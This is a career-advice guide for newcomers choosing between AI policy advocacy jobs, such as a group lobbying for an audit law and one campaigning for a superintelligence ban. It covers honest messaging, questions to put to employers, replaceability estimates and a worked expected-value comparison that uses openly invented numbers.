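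Some jobs last only as long as a campaign. *Distributed Organizer Contractor* offered $2,000 a week to help students on more than 100 campuses plan walkouts in October 2026 to demand a pause in AI development. The contract ran for six to eight weeks, so a full-time organiser would earn at most $16,000. Contractors in the United States usually pay for their own health insurance and get no paid leave.

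A short contract can still be a good trial for a student or someone between jobs. GovAI's one-year research post gives people longer to produce work that a later employer can read. Permanent jobs aren't always secure either, as the Center for AI Policy's staff found when it ran out of money. The risk is greatest for people who moved to Washington for the job and for foreigners whose right to stay depends on their employer.

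## How can a newcomer compare particular job offers?

Suppose a newcomer has two offers, one from a group that lobbies for an audit law and one from a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It saves time to start with the steps that can eliminate an offer and leave the estimates for later:

1. Write down your own beliefs about the risk and about what would reduce it.
2. Rule out any group whose main demand or conduct you couldn't defend.
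3. Check the group's record.
4. Estimate what you would add beyond the person who would otherwise get the job.
5. Weigh what the job would teach you against what could go wrong.
6. Test the work cheaply.
7. Choose, and set a date to review the choice.

80,000 Hours' *How to make tough career decisions* also recommends writing down four to seven priorities, because people tend to judge jobs on too few. It suggests being honest about selfish motives, since people rarely last in a job that ignores them. The best time to write the list is before the interviews, so that liking an interviewer doesn't change the answers.

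### Which groups to rule out

80,000 Hours suggests dropping an option if many people think it would do harm, unless you can change the job to avoid the harm. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most jobs in AI policy advocacy. Some critics think PauseAI US drives away allies, while others think groups that back modest laws give politicians an excuse to do nothing more.

A more useful test is whether the newcomer could defend the group's demand and conduct to a well-informed critic. Practising on a sceptical friend for ten minutes should help. Someone who keeps wanting to disown the group's blockades or its largest donor should probably turn the job down.

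80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) argues that people shouldn't excuse taking a job they consider harmful on the grounds that somebody else would do it anyway. The employer might not find anyone else, and an able recruit could do more harm than the next candidate would have. Many moral theories also forbid causing a harm that someone else was about to cause, such as shooting a person just before a hitman would.

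Few people agree with everything their employer says, so an offer is harder to judge when a newcomer could defend the group's demand but wouldn't have chosen it. How comfortable that job would be depends a lot on what the group expects its staff to say.

### When does tailoring a message become misleading?

Advocates choose what to emphasise for each audience, and 80,000 Hours warns that people who find this frustrating probably won't enjoy the work. There is some evidence that changing the emphasis helps. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It concludes that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. But people who worry about jobs won't necessarily support the laws that a group worried about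 extinction wants.

The mildest kind of tailoring changes only the words. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to avoid hyperbole and say "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", which makes the message plainer without hiding anything. PauseAI tells its volunteers to emphasise uncertainty, which is useful because exaggeration can also mislead people.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour think much other tailoring is lying. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they describe people who privately want AGI development to stop but publicly back something milder because they fear nobody would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour consider hiding a belief lying if it predictably leaves others with a false impression, even when every sentence is true.

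Alfour later devised ControlAI's plan for briefing lawmakers. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), he argues that most policymakers have never heard about extinction risk, so advocacy groups worry too much about persuasion and respectability.

One reader of the 2023 post replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't mislead people elsewhere about preferring $20. By this standard, many advocates are not lying when they ask for less than they want. An advocate would be lying, though, if they told a legislator that audits would make AI safe while privately thinking that only a halt would.

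Another reader gave the example of Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that "we cause significant harm to the world". The reader called this a lie of omission, assuming that Altman's worst fear was extinction. Altman's first answer followed the senator's lead, but his second was much vaguer than the remark the senator had quoted.

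Softened messages may also fail to persuade. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares recalls advising the drafters of SB 1047 to say openly that AI could cause extinction. Politicians later discussed AI regulation in terms of competition with China or protecting big companies, which Soares took as a sign that they had missed the point. He argues that the bill's modest request looked "fishy" because people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed.

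Soares concedes that this evidence fits both views. The reception of MIRI's book is better evidence for frankness, since five of the seven national security professionals MIRI approached praised it strongly. But praising a book is easier than voting for a law, and at that point none of the members of Congress who privately liked the book would endorse it publicly.

García Martínez describes a workable approach used at ControlAI, which gives Labour and Conservative lawmakers the same account of the problem, the same solutions and the same request, but introduces them differently to each party. With Labour, for example, its staff can ask the government to keep its promise to put voluntary safety commitments into law. García Martínez also thinks that advocates who believe in extinction risk don't help lawmakers by concealing that belief.

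A newcomer can test an adviser's pitch to a Republican by imagining a Democrat in the room. If the adviser wouldn't have to take anything back, they are only choosing what to emphasise.

### Working for a group whose demand isn't your own

It's easier to stay honest when asking for less than you want than when asking for more. Someone who wants a ban can lobby for audits and truthfully say they would help. Someone who thinks audits are enough would have a harder time at a group campaigning for a ban, because the job would involve telling lawmakers that nothing less will do. They might hope that the larger demand makes audits easier to win, but they would still be telling lawmakers something they don't believe.

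The person lobbying for audits will also face a hard question when a legislator asks whether the bill is enough to prevent a catastrophe. An honest answer might be "No, but it's a start." A newcomer can ask at the interview whether staff are allowed to say that. If they aren't, Leahy and Alfour's criticism applies to the job.

Temperament matters as well. MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development and believes nothing less will prevent disaster. People who share that belief may find it painful to negotiate away parts of a bill at a group like Encode, even if they accept that the compromise is sensible.

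### What to ask an employer

Public records and reporting show part of what a group has done, and an interview can show how it makes decisions and whether it is candid about them. The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which bill would you refuse to support? | "One that overrides state audit laws without requiring audits. We opposed a bill like that in June." | "We judge every bill on its merits." |
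| Which campaign failed, and why? | "Our first audit bill died in committee. We met the chair too late, so now we start there." | "We learn something from every campaign." |
| Who can veto a position? | "The director decides. The board can overrule her and did so once. Funders have no say." | "We're very collaborative." |
| How long will the money last? | "Fourteen months at current spending. One donor gives 60% and decides on renewal in March." | "Our funders are really committed." |
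| What may staff say in public? | "Anything about AI risk under your own name. We approve comments on current bills. Here's the written policy." | "Just use common sense." |

Good answers contain details a newcomer can check, such as a bill, a date or a document. A group in the middle of a negotiation can't tell applicants what it would settle for, but it can describe a past negotiation. It also helps to ask two people the same question separately, particularly the one about vetoes, because a junior employee may have seen a funder's influence that the director doesn't mention.

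*Things to check about a job or internship* recommends talking to people who have left, and looking for references the employer wouldn't have chosen. It also suggests asking about recent staff turnover and whether the group expects new employees to delete old posts. If an employer makes a spoken promise, the applicant can send a message summarising it and asking for confirmation.

A shortage of other applicants deserves an explanation too, since the people who stayed away may know something that the newcomer doesn't.

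### How much would one person add?

80,000 Hours used to explain replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have done many of those operations, so the surgeon's choice of career saves fewer than 100 lives. In a 2015 article, 80,000 Hours still accepted this reasoning but apologised for presenting it too simply, which may have discouraged people from taking useful jobs.

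Taking a job can still make a considerable difference when there are other candidates, though less than if there were none. An employer may leave a skilled job empty if its first choice declines, and the first choice may be much better than the second. Hiring one person also frees the runner-up to do useful work elsewhere, which may free someone else in turn, so taking a job can add one worker to the field as a whole.

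A newcomer can roughly estimate how much they would add to a group by starting with its size. If ten people contribute equally, each accounts for 10% of what the group achieves. If the runner-up would have done the job 60% as well as the newcomer, the newcomer adds 10% × 0.4 = 4%. In a group of five, if the runner-up would have done the job half as well, the newcomer adds 20% × 0.5 = 10%. In practice, staff never contribute equally, and a good lobbyist may account for far more of a group's effect than a good events manager.

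The employer knows more about the other candidates than you do, so 80,000 Hours suggests asking what it would do if it couldn't hire you. A commenter on *Things to check about a job or internship* asked employers how strongly they preferred the commenter to the next candidate, and got answers that seemed honest. The commenter also noted that if everyone asked this and turned down the job whenever the runner-up was close, it would go to the best candidate who hadn't thought of asking.

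Another commenter expected the gap between candidates to be smaller at large, prestigious organisations, because they attract stronger applicants. A new group might have no good second choice, so a newcomer could matter more there, but new groups are also more likely to achieve nothing.

### A worked comparison

This example uses invented numbers. Job A is at the group of ten, which raises an audit bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and passing the bill is worth 1 unit. Job B is at the group of five, which raises the chance of a ban on superintelligence by 0.2 percentage points, and the ban is worth 50 units. Each job's value is the change in the law's chance of passing, multiplied by the law's value and by the share of the group's effect that the newcomer adds.

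| Assumptions | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.05 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.002 | 0.002 × 50 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
| The ban is worth only 10 units | 0.002 | 0.002 × 10 × 0.10 = 0.002 |
| Backlash against Job B's group also lowers the ban's chance by 0.1 points | 0.002 | 0.001 × 50 × 0.10 = 0.005 |
| Job B's group raises the ban's chance by only 0.02 points | 0.002 | 0.0002 × 50 × 0.10 = 0.001 |
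| Job A's group could hire nobody else, so the newcomer adds the full 10% | 0.05 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.010 |

With the original numbers, Job B is worth five times as much as Job A. The two jobs would be worth the same if the ban were worth 10 units. Backlash of 0.1 points would halve Job B's value, and backlash of more than 0.2 points would make it negative, in which case a more effective recruit might do more damage.

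The calculation shows which assumption decides the result. Here, the same job comes out ahead whether a ban is worth 100 audit laws or 80, but someone who puts the figure near 10 needs to estimate it more carefully. The calculation also shows how much an employer's answer could matter. If Job A's group has no runner-up, Job B's advantage shrinks from fivefold to twofold, and backlash of 0.1 points would then make the jobs equal.

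The calculation can't show how valuable a ban would be, because that depends on beliefs about the size of the risk, the difficulty of alignment and whether governments would enforce the ban. Nor can anyone measure whether a campaign raises the chance of a ban by 0.2 points or 0.02, and that difference reverses the ranking. A fivefold advantage built on such guesses is a weak reason to choose Job B, though it would be a much stronger one if Job B stayed ahead under every assumption the newcomer found plausible.

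### Do specialised groups help or hinder one another?

The table leaves out any effect the two groups have on each other. Supporters of specialisation expect the groups to help each other, as in the scheme of movement roles that PauseAI borrows from Bill Moyer. Campaigners can alarm lawmakers about a problem, and lobbyists can then offer those lawmakers a draft bill, so each group needs the other. If that is right, a newcomer should go wherever their skills are scarcest, even if they slightly prefer another group's demand.

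Leahy and Alfour's experience suggests that groups can also undermine one another. When they argued for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Leahy and Alfour blamed this on colleagues who loudly supported responsible scaling policies, in which companies set conditions for developing more powerful models. They also complained that Dario Amodei had used such a policy to make a moratorium look extreme. 80,000 Hours warns of a different harm, that one badly run meeting can end other groups' access to a lawmaker.

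These effects could outweigh the benefits in the worked example. Suppose passing the audit bill would make legislators feel they had dealt with AI, and so lower the chance of a ban by 2 points. Job A's group raises the bill's chance by 5 points, so it lowers the ban's chance by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points. With a ban worth 50 units, the expected loss is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 units, which cancels the group's whole benefit of 0.05 × 1. Or suppose the campaign for a ban scared off moderate legislators and cut the audit bill's chance by 10 points. The expected loss would be 0.1 units, which would cancel the benefit of Job B's group.

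Groups that describe the same danger can ask for different things without contradicting each other. For example, Malo Bourgon of MIRI could sign the September letter to the Senate without MIRI giving up its larger demand. Groups conflict more seriously when one tells lawmakers that another's proposal is unnecessary or worthless. An applicant can therefore ask what staff say when a legislator brings up a rival proposal, and whether the group has ever changed its plans to avoid damaging an ally's bill.

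### Career capital and the worst case

80,000 Hours suggests imagining how each job would turn out in the best 5% of cases and the worst 5%. If a job at a small campaign group goes badly, the money might run out after eight months and congressional offices might distrust anyone who worked there. At an established lobbying group, a newcomer might spend three years on a bill that never gets a vote, but would still leave with contacts and experience of negotiating a bill.

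80,000 Hours recommends having a Plan B, a nearby alternative if the job doesn't work out, and a Plan Z, such as living on savings or taking a temporary job, for the worst case. If Plan Z would be intolerable, the newcomer should change the plan, perhaps by saving for a year first. 80,000 Hours would usually eliminate an option that could bankrupt someone or ruin their reputation, even if its expected value looked high.

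When two jobs have similar downsides, it can make sense to try the one with the better best case, because a person can leave if it goes badly. If the offers are still close, it may be wise to start with the job that would be easier to leave for the other.

80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* adds that much policy change happens in short periods that are hard to predict. It favours jobs that let people build a broad network, see policymaking up close and produce work they can point to. These benefits are useful whichever bill Congress takes up next, but they matter less to someone who expects the decisive vote within a year. That person has more reason to consider what the organisation can do now.

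Scoring each job from one to ten on each priority can make the choice clearer, but the newcomer shouldn't simply take the job with the highest total. If they are disappointed by which job comes out ahead, they have probably left something off their list of priorities.

### Test the work, then set a review date

80,000 Hours recommends starting with the cheapest tests:

- One or two hours of reading.
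- A two-hour conversation with someone who does the job.
- About 20 hours talking to three more people and reading a book or two.
- A project of one to four weeks, such as volunteering or applying for jobs.
- A placement or other commitment of 2 to 24 months.

A good small advocacy project is to ask one's own legislator for a meeting, prepare a one-page summary and follow up afterwards. Someone who dreads sending the second reminder may not enjoy government affairs work. Ben and Severin ran sessions in which volunteers practised explaining AI risk in mock conversations, and two friends could do the same in an evening.

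Some small organisations begin with a trial in which either side can end the arrangement. One contributor to *Things to check about a job or internship* describes a three-month trial and would be wary of an employer that refused to discuss one. A trial is riskier for someone who would have to give up a secure job or whose visa depends on staying employed, so they should agree on the notice period and pay beforehand.

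After choosing, the newcomer should schedule a review for six months or a year later and write down in advance what would make them reconsider. The list might include the group dropping the clause they joined to defend, its main funder leaving, or having to tell a lawmaker something they don't believe. It should also include changes in their own beliefs, such as coming to expect advanced AI much sooner.
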